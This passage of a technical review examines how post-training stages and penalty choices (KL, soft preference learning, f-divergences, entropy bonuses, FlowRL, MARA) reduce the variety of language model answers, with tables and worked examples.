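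Kirk and colleagues did not measure the base model, so their experiment cannot show how much variety supervised tuning had already removed. They also ran initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions, and found no meaningful difference in variety between the supervised and RLHF versions. They suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers. Supervised tuning may also have already narrowed these models, because their training answers came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had itself been post-trained.

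The stage at which variety appears to be lost can also depend on how variety is measured. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured variety in both next-token predictions and finished answers, and found that supervised and reward-based tuning affected the two differently.

### Three training routes from one base model

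Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which all come from the same base model by three training routes.

The Think route produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated the reasoning and answers for its supervised stage. DPO and then reinforcement learning followed. The Instruct route produces a model that answers directly. It starts from the Think model's supervised checkpoint and adds a second round of supervised tuning on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning. These examples come from more sources, including several GPT models. The Instruct model then goes through its own DPO stage and the same kind of reinforcement learning.

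The third route, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Ettinger and colleagues trained separate versions on mathematics, code, precise instruction following and a general mix. Two further versions had longer training on mathematics or code.

Karouzos and colleagues tested every checkpoint on 15 tasks, sampling 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers. The table shows how much mean embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score, and how much remained at the end. The RL-Zero figures are averages over its six versions.

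| Task | Think: supervised, DPO, RL | Think: kept | Instruct: supervised, DPO, RL | Instruct: kept | RL-Zero: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62, −4, +4 | 38% | −38, −23, −5 | 34% | 93% |
| PRISM (contested topics) | −75, −3, +1 | 22% | −65, −11, −1 | 22% | 95% |
| WildBench (user requests) | −52, −2, +6 | 52% | −61, −2, −1 | 35% | 89% |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | −56, −6, −1 | 37% | −49, −9, −4 | 37% | 100% |
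| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −64, −6, 0 | 30% | −39, +21, −37 | 45% | 95% |

In the Think route, supervised tuning accounts for nearly all of the loss. The Instruct route's figure of 38 per cent is the net result of two rounds of supervised tuning. The first removed 62 per cent of the base model's variety, and the second restored some of it. Karouzos and colleagues think the recovery is probably due to the second round's broader range of sources. But that round also removed the written reasoning and retrained a model that had already narrowed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sources. The second round did not always restore variety, either. On WildBench, the Instruct model had less variety after its supervised stage than the Think model had.

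On PRISM, the most relevant task for value-laden questions, both routes lose 78 per cent of the base model's variety. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different answers, falls from 4.6 to 1.6 for both. The final models give similar answers in wording that is roughly three times as varied as the base model's.

Contradiction scores on PRISM fell much less. The base model scored 1.09, the final Think model 1.04 and the final Instruct model 0.95, where a score above 1 means contradiction outweighs entailment. These scores don't show whether the Think model's remaining contradictions reflect different stances or incoherence. If they reflect different stances, the 78 per cent figure overstates the model's loss of perspective diversity.

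### Answers without the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning models give similar answers because writing out their reasoning keeps leading them to the same conclusion. They inserted an empty block where the reasoning would normally go, which made the Think models answer directly. On PRISM, the final model's embedding distance rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model. They conclude that suppressing the reasoning does not restore variety on any task, and that training has built the narrowing into the model's weights.

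Their own summarisation scores contradict the second claim. On Reddit posts, suppressing the reasoning raised the distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Summaries of news articles also regained some variety. But the summaries got worse. On the Reddit posts, the share of the Think model's summaries that a judge model preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38 per cent to about 13 per cent. Some of the recovered variety may therefore be mistakes.

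The PRISM result is more convincing, although the test makes the model answer directly when it had learned to reason first. Its direct answers may therefore not show how varied a model trained without reasoning would be.

### Errors and narrowing among correct answers

Base models make many mistakes, and training that removes those mistakes will reduce variety even if the model can still give every acceptable answer. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from other losses of variety on six tasks with checkable answers, by measuring embedding distance among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones.

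On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. This suggests that about 70 per cent of the overall drop was narrowing among correct answers.

Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat lower shares for mathematics, between 57 and 64 per cent. They report 83 per cent for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions when a program can check the result, and less than 10 per cent for HumanEval, a coding test. These shares are approximate, and some do not match the paper's detailed scores. For MBPP, another coding test, the paper reports 38 per cent, but the share calculated from the final Think model's scores is about 65 per cent.

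The comparison among correct answers also covers different problems for different models. A problem counts only if the model solves it at least twice in 16 attempts, so the base model's score leaves out many of the harder problems that the Think model can solve. If easier problems have fewer distinct solutions, the comparison would understate the narrowing.

This calculation is impossible for value-laden questions, because no checker can decide which answers are errors. Some of the variety lost on PRISM was probably worthless. A judge model preferred the final Think model's answers to the base model's in 94 per cent of comparisons, and some of the base model's answers may have been rambling or off topic. But filtering the answers by the judge's scores could remove unpopular positions along with bad writing. If the judge gave low marks to essays that recommended a tax cut, losing that recommendation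 would count as removing errors.

Researchers could use a narrower filter that removes only incoherent and irrelevant answers, then count the positions in the rest. This would show how much of the loss involves defensible answers, but not whether losing them is harmful.

### How much of the loss comes from rewards

The Olmo 3 results count against the idea that reward maximisation directly causes most narrowing. Supervised tuning maximises no reward, yet it removed far more variety in the Think route than DPO and reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning on its own preserved 93 per cent of the variety. But these figures may understate the effect of rewards for several reasons.

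Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used mostly verifiable rewards. In theory, differences in reward between defensible answers cause severe narrowing, but verifiable rewards create few such differences. A reward for solving equations, for example, does not favour any position on a contested topic. None of the three routes tests reinforcement learning on contested questions with a reward model trained on human preferences.

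The RL-Zero models may also have kept their variety because training changed them so little. On PRISM, the judge preferred their answers to the base model's between 52 and 63 per cent of the time, depending on the version. Even on GSM8K, they solved between 50 and 61 per cent of the problems, and the base model solved 56 per cent.

The version trained on the general mix is a partial exception. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, the judge preferred its answers 77 per cent of the time, and its embedding distance was about half the base model's. But the Vendi score fell only from 2.2 to 2.0, so a few stray answers by the base model could account for much of the difference in distance. This is weak evidence of narrowing, but it suggests the 93 per cent average does not apply to every kind of reward or task.

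The loss during DPO is harder to separate from reward maximisation, since DPO has the same optimum as penalised reward maximisation. DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points (37 per cent) in the Instruct route and four of the remaining 38 (about 10 per cent) in the Think route. Earlier stages had already removed much of the Think model's variety, leaving less for DPO to remove. A stage's measured effect therefore depends partly on the stages before it.

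The stage that reduces variety most can also change with model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) examines story writing in OLMo 2, the previous generation of these models, using the branching factor, which is roughly the number of next tokens a model is effectively choosing between. At seven billion parameters, supervised tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent. At 13 billion, DPO reduced it more, by 25.6 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent for supervised tuning. In a separate set of checkpoints that included RLHF, supervised tuning again caused the largest fall. These results concern token choices, which may vary even when the stories have similar plots.

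Rewards may also have reduced variety indirectly, through the supervised data. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were trained with reinforcement learning before they generated examples for Olmo 3. If rewards had narrowed these teacher models' answers, supervised tuning would pass on that narrowing, and the loss would appear at the supervised stage in a comparison of Olmo 3 checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure the teachers' variety, so this explanation is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

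The results from Kirk and colleagues are consistent with the idea that human-written data preserves more variety. Their model fine-tuned on human-written summaries was much more varied than the one trained further with RLHF. But the model and tasks were different, and without a score for the base model we cannot tell whether the human-written data made the difference. A better test would fine-tune copies of one base model on answers to the same prompts from three sources: people, a base model and a reward-trained assistant.

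### Training towards one side of a value question

A controlled experiment on value-laden questions shows that supervised tuning can narrow models' answers without rewards at any stage of the experiment. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable options, representing opposite ends of a cultural dimension such as individualism and collectivism. For each of the six dimensions, the researchers trained separate copies of each model towards each end.

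Supervised tuning of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1 all made the favoured side increasingly dominant. With supervised tuning, the models chose that side on nearly all unseen questions after seeing only a small fraction of the training data. The shift also extended to topics absent from training and to answers in the models' own words.

Some narrowing was inevitable because every supervised example favoured the same side. Real training data is rarely so uniform, so we can't infer from the experiment how much each stage contributes to narrowing in a released model. The experiment does show that what the training data favours can matter more than whether the method uses a reward.

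The models also became less steerable. Dierking and colleagues described the opposing principle in the prompt and told the models to follow it, even if they would otherwise recommend something else. The models could do this before training, but as training continued they increasingly chose the favoured side anyway. For DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty reduced steerability further.

In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which option matched the requested principle. In a small share, it could still recognise the principle but refused to follow it. Training the models only to recognise the matching options restored much of their steerability, but their default answers still mostly favoured the side they had been trained towards.

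## Changing the penalty: KL, other divergences and entropy

The KL penalty is the only part of the usual training objective that ties a model to its more varied starting point. Developers can strengthen the penalty, split it into parts or replace it.

### A larger KL coefficient

The simplest change is to raise β. As β grows, the optimum moves back towards the reference model and has a lower average reward. For the inequality question, suppose the reference model matches the survey and the rewards reflect the survey's split. Always recommending the minimum wage would then raise the average reward by 0.57. The table shows how much of that gain remains at the optimum.

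| β | Minimum-wage answers | Share of the reward gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.998% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 81% | 59% |
| 10 | 58% | 7% |

Lower reward on a contested recommendation may not matter, but the same coefficient, β, also limits how much training can improve the writing. If a clear essay scores one unit more than a muddled one and both start out equally likely, the optimal policy favours the clear essay by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1, but by only 1.1 to 1 at β = 10. A penalty strong enough to preserve the survey's proportions would therefore leave the model writing about as badly as before.

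Experiments also show a drawback at much smaller coefficients. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write SQL database queries, which can be checked automatically. With a KL coefficient above 0.02, the model learned no better than one trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, so they settled on 0.01. But the best value depends on the method and task. When Slocum and colleagues copied an existing DPO recipe for a chat model, they raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 because this substantially improved the model's problem-solving.

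A larger coefficient may not increase variety much either. In the summarisation experiment by Kirk and colleagues, it reduced both variety and quality. Xiao and colleagues trained two small models on conversations with an assistant. Raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.1 to 1 increased the entropy of Llama-2-7B's answers from 0.92 to 1.05 and left OPT-1.3B's almost unchanged, at 1.85 and 1.84.

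### Soft preference learning

Soft preference learning, Slocum and colleagues' method, gives separate coefficients to the two parts of the KL penalty, the entropy and the cross-entropy (the pull towards answers that the reference model finds likely):

E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] + α H(π) + β Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

Setting α equal to β gives the usual KL penalty. In general, the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · e^(r(y)/α)

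For two answers, where a share p of raters prefers y to y′, the ratio of their probabilities is

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [ π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) ]^(β/α) · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/α)

Suppose that raters split 80 to 20 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. The first factor is then 1. At α = 0.1 the second factor is 4¹⁰, which produces the near-certainty of ordinary RLHF. At α = 1 it is 4, so the model gives the two answers 80 and 20 per cent of the time. The table shows the settings in between for β = 0.1.

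| α | α/β | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 97% |
| 1 | 10 | 80% |

If the reference model is not flat, α = 1 no longer gives exact proportions, but a small β limits the distortion. On the inequality question, with a reference model that matches the survey, α = 1 and β = 0.1 would give 58, 19, 14 and 9 per cent. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 10 would give the same shares, but it would favour the clear essay over the muddled one by only 1.1 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 under soft preference learning.

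The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole answers. Soft preference learning takes the probability that the DPO optimum gives each complete answer, raises it to the power β/α and rescales, which keeps the answers in the same order of likelihood. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, so raising it makes absurd tokens slightly more likely at every step, and a long answer is likely to contain several.

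To train a model this way without reinforcement learning, Slocum and colleagues changed the DPO loss to

−log σ( α log[π(y | x) / π(y′ | x)] − β log[π_ref(y | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] )

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between assistant replies, with β = 0.1 and α/β between 1 and 11. For comparison, they sampled from a DPO model at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5 and tried sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens.

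The experiments used three measures of variety, which were embedding distance and a judge model's scores for logical disagreement and for content. The three measures of quality were performance on Arena-Hard (a benchmark of mostly programming and business queries), the score from a separate reward model, and likelihood under the reference model. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than token temperature on all nine pairs of measures, and beat every sampling method on six. Its quality also fell as α rose, but its answers never became mostly nonsense. At the highest temperatures, the judge model rated content as less varied, which suggests that it was unreliable on badly degraded text.

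Slocum and colleagues recommend a setting between ordinary DPO and proportionality, partly because of the measured fall in quality. They suggest that noise in the ratings is another reason. Raters of HH-RLHF disagree 37 per cent of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error. A proportional model reproduces the errors that amplification would remove. If one rater in five prefers a muddled essay by mistake, the model will write it a fifth of the time.

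This compromise weakens the claim to represent minorities. Slocum and colleagues describe α/β = 2 as raising variety with little degradation, but in theory that setting still turns an 80 to 20 split into 99.9 to 0.1. The trained models may be less concentrated than this theoretical optimum, because training is not guaranteed to reach it. A gain in measured variety therefore shows that the method changes the model's samples, but not that it restores proportions.

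The drawback is clearer on mathematics problems. Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral model on a broad set of chat and reasoning preferences and tested it on GSM8K. With α/β = 1.1, it solved 58 per cent of the hardest problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 49 per cent for DPO and 54 per cent for DPO at a slightly raised token temperature. On the easy problems, however, its single-attempt success rate was 24 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for DPO. When they also excluded unlikely tokens during sampling, DPO did best on the hard problems.

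They then checked calibration on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and MMLU. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that options it gives 70 per cent probability are right about 70 per cent of the time. DPO made calibration worse than in the supervised model it started from, but raising α/β soon made it better than in that model, with similar accuracy. Because these questions have correct answers, the result shows less overconfidence about facts but gives little evidence about whether the model's opinions would match a survey.

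Slocum and colleagues tested value-laden questions with the Political Compass, an online test of agreement with political statements. Each model wrote 32 free-text responses to each of 60 statements, and GPT-4o mini scored each response from 1 for strong disagreement to 4 for strong agreement. At α/β = 2, scores for the median statement were more widely spread than with ordinary DPO, and about as widely spread as with DPO at a token temperature of 1.4. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested their methods specifically on value-laden questions, so this test provides the most direct evidence on such questions for any of the three approaches.

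This evidence is still thin. Greater spread doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to any population's views, and the scale has no neutral point. In one published example, DPO's even-handed essay on whether class divides people more than nationality counts as disagreement. The high-temperature response to the same statement breaks down into fragments of words and code, yet the judge scored it as strong agreement. Some of the measured spread may therefore come from arbitrary scores for unreadable text, though the published responses from soft preference learning are much more coherent.

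### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues first specified the distribution they wanted, then worked out which penalty would produce it. Their target gives each answer a probability of e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(y′)), which reproduces the reward model's preferences and does not depend on the starting model. They require this only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or preference, not for questions with a single right answer.

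Suppose that each answer earns a bonus R that depends on its probability π. At the optimum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every answer. On the target distribution, r equals ln π plus a constant, which leaves the condition

R(π) + πR′(π) = −ln π + constant

The solution is R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π. Neither constant affects which policy is best, because each adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy does. The objective is therefore

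E_{y∼π}[ r(y) − ln π(y) ]

This is soft preference learning with α = 1 and β = 0. If the four options in the inequality question were single letters and the rewards reflected the survey exactly, the optimal policy would give them probabilities of 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, regardless of the reference model's probabilities.

Removing the reference model entirely worked badly for free text. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the tokens in a text. Without the reference model, perplexity was 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under an ordinary KL penalty, and the answers no longer read like natural language. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose only from 5.48 to 7.15.

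They attribute the problem to the number of possible answers. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, nearly all meaningless. Even if each meaningless string scored 50 units below a good answer, together they would have about 10²⁵ times its weight. Because the guarantee applies to individual texts, the number of texts also affects how often each position appears. If there were twice as many equally good essays for education as for the minimum wage, the optimum would recommend education twice as often.

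The conditional form uses the reference model again, to decide which term applies to each answer. If the answer's probability under the reference model is at or above a threshold, the entropy bonus, −ln π(y), applies. Otherwise the ordinary KL term, −ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)], does. Xiao and colleagues prove that, among the answers at or above the threshold, the optimum still matches the reward model's preferences. They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Hardly any 100-token answer has a probability that high, so the thresholds presumably apply to single tokens, and the proof for whole answers may not apply exactly to that version.

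To test the method, they trained both models on HH-RLHF and sampled two responses to each test prompt. They used KL divergence to compare the trained model's relative probabilities for the two responses with the reward model's preference between them. In the results they highlight, the average divergence fell by 29 per cent for Llama, from 2.23 to 1.57, and by 41 per cent for OPT, from 1.16 to 0.68. The remaining gaps are still large. If the reward model were evenly split and the trained model completely certain, the divergence would be 0.69. It would be 1.57 if the trained model were completely certain of a response that the reward model favours only 21 per cent of the time. As with their test of the reference model, differences in length probably account for much of the remaining gaps.

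The method also failed to increase variety on Xiao and colleagues' own measure, entropy. Entropy was lower than under the KL penalty at every threshold and every value of β, at 0.79 compared with 1.05 in the Llama comparison. They suggest that the method may concentrate the model on responses above the threshold. Responses also grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The language model matched a reward model more closely on pairs of texts, but this does not show that it expressed more positions.

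### Other divergences

Another approach keeps a single penalty but measures distance from the reference model differently. An f-divergence uses a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to penalise changes in each answer's probability:

D_f( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ π_ref(y) f( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The usual reverse KL has f(u) = u ln u, and forward KL has f(u) = −ln u. At the optimum, each answer that the policy still gives satisfies

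r(y) = β f′( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + λ

where λ is the same for every answer. Equally rewarded answers therefore keep their original ratio for any of these penalties. The choice of f affects only how sharply the optimum responds to differences in reward, which is why Xiao and colleagues could show that no f-divergence removes the reference model's influence.

In 2023, Wang and colleagues used this relation to generalise DPO. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so λ cancels and the loss becomes

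−log σ( β f′[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − β f′[π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] )

With reverse KL as the penalty, generalised DPO is the same as ordinary DPO. Slocum and colleagues included the generalised version in their comparisons on chat prompts, with penalties ranging from reverse KL to forward KL. They stopped at forward KL because going further produced incoherent text.

Penalties with the same β can differ greatly in strength. For the two equally likely answers from the earlier comparison, with rewards 0.05 apart and β = 0.01, reverse KL gave a split of 99.3 to 0.7 and forward KL gave 91 to 9. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two models symmetrically, would give the lower-reward answer a probability of less than 0.01 per cent. For small changes in probability, Jensen–Shannon is only a quarter as strong as either KL. Raising its β to 0.04 to compensate gives a split of about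 97 to 3, which is between the two KL results. Comparisons between divergences therefore need to test each one at a range of β values.

Li and colleagues tested forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using only mathematics and SQL tasks. Their method samples eight answers to each training prompt from the starting model, then separates the prompts the model nearly always gets right from the rest. On the harder prompts, the model trains on reward alone. On the easier ones, it trains only to stay close to the starting model's correct answers.

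The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after training on queries from Bird, an SQL benchmark. The model did not train on Spider, another SQL benchmark. "One answer" is the percentage of problems the model solves in one attempt when it always picks the most likely token, and pass@16 is the percentage it solves at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
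|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

Reverse and forward KL did almost equally well on Bird, but forward KL did better on problems unlike the training data. When Li and colleagues gave the SQL-trained models mathematics problems, the average score across several attempts was 61.0 for forward KL and 48.5 for reverse KL, compared with 52.4 for no penalty and 60.4 before training. None of the trained models in the table reached the starting model's pass@16 on either SQL benchmark. When the researchers used every prompt for both the reward and the penalty, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4.

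A high pass@16 shows that a model can still find correct answers, but not how many different ones it gives. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to measuring variety, Li and colleagues built a model that wrote SQL solutions in five styles, trained it further, and sampled 32 answers to each question. After training with reverse KL, most answers were in one style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mix.

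They blame the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL, but GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation for penalised rewards. In theory, equally successful styles should keep their original shares under either KL penalty, so the cause may instead be drift during training or small differences in how often each style succeeds. The comparison also changes more than the direction of the KL, because the reverse KL baseline combined reward and penalty on the same prompts, whereas the new method separated them. There is some evidence that direction matters too, since pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1 to 83.6 as penalties part-way between the two KLs moved closer to forward KL.

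Li and colleagues acknowledge that their forward KL method in effect replays the starting model's correct answers, much as supervised tuning would. Using it on value-laden questions would require another way to choose which answers to replay. If a developer replayed only the essays a judge scored highest, the replayed set would also lose the positions the judge scored low.

### Entropy bonuses on tokens

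A cheaper way to encourage variety is to reward the model for being uncertain about its next token. If H_t is the entropy of the model's probabilities for token t, the objective becomes

E_{y∼π}[ r(y) + c Σ_t H_t ]

where c sets the size of the bonus. On average, the token entropies add up to the entropy of the whole answer, so the bonus does reward variety among answers. But if each answer takes one position, that entropy has two parts:

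H(answer) = H(position) + H(wording, given the position)

The bonus rewards entropy in wording and in positions equally, but wording can supply far more of it. In the earlier example, the model always recommends the minimum wage but chooses evenly between two synonyms at 60 points in a 300-token essay. Those choices contribute 60 × ln 2, or about 41.6 nats. Matching the survey's spread of positions would contribute only 1.17 nats.

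With c = 0.01, the synonyms earn a bonus of 0.42 and don't lower the reward if the reward model scores them equally. Switching from always giving the minimum-wage answer to matching the survey's proportions would add a bonus of 0.012 but lower the reward by 0.57. The best policy therefore varies its synonyms but always makes the same recommendation. Even if the four positions deserved equal rewards, a scoring error of 0.05 in favour of one would outweigh the bonus for using all four.

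A much larger entropy bonus would eventually make varied positions worthwhile, and Slocum and colleagues note that the bonus they use is orders of magnitude larger than those common in reinforcement learning. But a large bonus also rewards meaningless text, as Xiao and colleagues found when they removed the reference model. If the bonus is averaged over tokens instead of summed, the choice of position contributes even less to it in a long answer.

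Experiments on other tasks fit this account. Sinha and colleagues trained a grid-world agent with an entropy bonus, but it still settled on one goal. Lee and colleagues rewarded varied wording in mathematics, but this did not increase the number of approaches. Neither experiment tested a token-entropy bonus on value-laden questions.

Li and colleagues describe research that concentrates on high-entropy tokens instead of treating all tokens alike. This could help if the method found the token where an essay commits to a position, but high entropy alone does not identify that token. A model that has narrowed to one recommendation will have very low entropy when it names the policy, and may have much higher entropy when it chooses the next adjective.

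## Training towards a target distribution

In distribution matching, developers choose how often each answer should appear, then train the model towards those probabilities. This controls the mix of answers more directly than adjusting a penalty does. The target probabilities can come from a reward or from samples of human answers.

### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, argue that reward maximisation leads reasoning models to overuse a few dominant solution methods. They instead give each answer a target probability of

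π̃(y | x) = e^(b·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where b controls how strongly the target favours higher rewards. The paper calls this multiplier β, but it works like the inverse of the KL coefficient β. At b = 1, an answer that scores one unit more than another should appear 2.7 times as often. At b = 15, the paper's setting, it should appear about three million times as often.

Z(x) is the sum of e^(b·r) over every possible answer, which is far too large to compute for free text. FlowRL estimates it with a small neural network that reads the language model's internal representation of the prompt. Both networks train on the loss

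( ln Z(x) + ln π(y | x) − b·r(x, y) )²

If the loss is zero for every answer, the policy equals the target. If an answer is more probable under the policy than under the target, the expression in brackets is positive and training lowers the answer's probability. The loss comes from generative flow networks, a method for producing objects such as molecules with probabilities proportional to a reward.

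### How FlowRL relates to reward maximisation

Zhu and colleagues prove that, on average, this loss has the same gradient as the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the target, up to a constant factor. Writing out that divergence gives

D_KL( π ‖ π̃ ) = Σ π(y) ln π(y) − b Σ π(y) r(y) + ln Z = −H(π) − b·E[r] + ln Z

The true Z does not depend on the policy. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising

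E[r] + (1/b)·H(π)

which is the average reward plus an entropy bonus. Zhu and colleagues derive this themselves, although they present the method as a departure from reward maximisation.

The version they trained is closer still to the usual objective, because it multiplies the target by the reference model's probabilities:

π̃(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(b·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The same algebra now gives E[r] − (1/b)·D_KL(π ‖ π_ref). This is ordinary reward maximisation with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1/15 (about 0.07), which is within the usual range for RLHF. GX-Chen and colleagues make the general point that regularised reinforcement learning already matches a distribution, so the important choice is which distribution to target.

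FlowRL's final loss includes two changes that make its target much narrower. It standardises rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and divides the log probabilities by the number of tokens. For answers of the same length L, with standardised rewards r̂, the loss is zero when

π(y) / π_ref(y) ∝ e^(b·L·r̂(y))

For 300-token essays, this is equivalent to a KL coefficient of only 0.0002. In the earlier group of four essays, the two that scored 0.8 have standardised rewards of +1, and the two that scored 0.7 have −1. Even without the length adjustment, the target would favour the higher-scoring essays by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Training stops long before it reaches this target, but it still pushes the model towards the position with the slightly higher score. As under any KL penalty, equally rewarded answers of the same length keep the relative probabilities they had under the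 reference model. Dymetman's warning about small β also applies, because a model that cannot represent the target exactly may do best by giving very few different answers.

### FlowRL's results in mathematics and code

The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem. The mathematics figures are averages over six benchmarks, and the code figures come from LiveCodeBench.

| Task and model | Before training | Proximal policy optimisation | GRPO | FlowRL |
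|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 32.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7 | 43.3 | 38.3 | 48.4 |
| Code, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.7 | 35.1 | 32.8 | 37.4 |

FlowRL had the best averages but not the best result on every test. On one set of competition problems, the 7B model scored 54.5 with FlowRL and 64.5 with GRPO.

The gains may also come more from the training procedure than from the target. To save computation, FlowRL reuses answers from a slightly older policy and reweights them to correct for the difference. Without that correction, the 7B model's average fell to 26.7. Reducing b from 15 to 5 instead, which makes the target flatter, lowered the average to 31.3, slightly below GRPO.

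Zhu and colleagues measured variety by having GPT-4o mini rate how much the solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, differed. FlowRL's score was nearly double that of proximal policy optimisation, the best of the other methods. But GPT-4o mini rated all the solutions, right or wrong, and even the 32B model solved fewer than a quarter of these problems, so much of the variety may have been among wrong solutions. Zhu and colleagues tested only mathematics and code, though other researchers have since tried FlowRL on moral dilemmas.

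A related method in *Beyond Mode Collapse* approximates a forward KL to a target built from each group of sampled answers. A forward KL to a fixed target penalises a policy for missing any answer in that target, unlike the forward KL penalty discussed earlier. But a target built from a group contains only the answers in that group, so the method cannot restore an option the model has stopped giving.

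### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the usual objective but change the rewards so that its optimum gives every good answer the same probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds three steps to an ordinary training update:

1. Choose a threshold τ, and count every sampled answer with a reward of at least τ as good.
2. Pick the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. This is the anchor, z.
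3. Replace the reward of each good answer y with r(z) + β[ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)], leaving the other rewards unchanged.

At the optimum, an answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β). The new reward makes this equal to π_ref(z) e^(r(z)/β) for every good answer.

In the worked example, the two acceptable answers start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and the ordinary optimum keeps this ratio of 2 to 1. At β = 0.1, MARA leaves the more common answer's reward at 1 and raises the other's to 1.07. The optimum then gives each acceptable answer a probability of almost exactly 50 per cent.

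This could help with open-ended questions, because small differences in score between two answers stop mattering once both reach the threshold. If τ were 0.7, essays scoring 0.8 and 0.7 would be equally likely, but if τ were 0.75, the essay scoring 0.7 would get no help.

MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts, not of the positions they take. An extra paragraph might lower an essay's log probability by 50, which at β = 0.01 would raise its reward by 0.5. That is ten times the 0.05 gap that a judge's slight preference might create. The adjustment could therefore favour long or strangely worded essays over unusual recommendations. A position with more acceptable essays would also get more of the total probability, as with Xiao and colleagues' preference matching.

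GX-Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in a small experiment with very short answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally if the format was correct. With ordinary training, all but one run settled on a single number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced the two numbers about equally often. Because the rewards were equal, the optimal policy under ordinary training should have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, the collapse probably came from drift during training.

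They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model, setting the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. The baseline was RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers. A second reward model scored answers to creative test prompts.

| Training | Second model's score | Distinct kinds of answer | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
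| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward KL version shows a reasonably clear gain over RLOO. Both versions made the wording more varied, but neither increased embedding diversity. The scores suggest that MARA did not harm quality, but the evidence that it produced more ideas is modest.

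### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues change the reward in a different way. They divide each answer's reward by its current probability p_i, which cancels the factor that makes common answers gain faster in ordinary updates:

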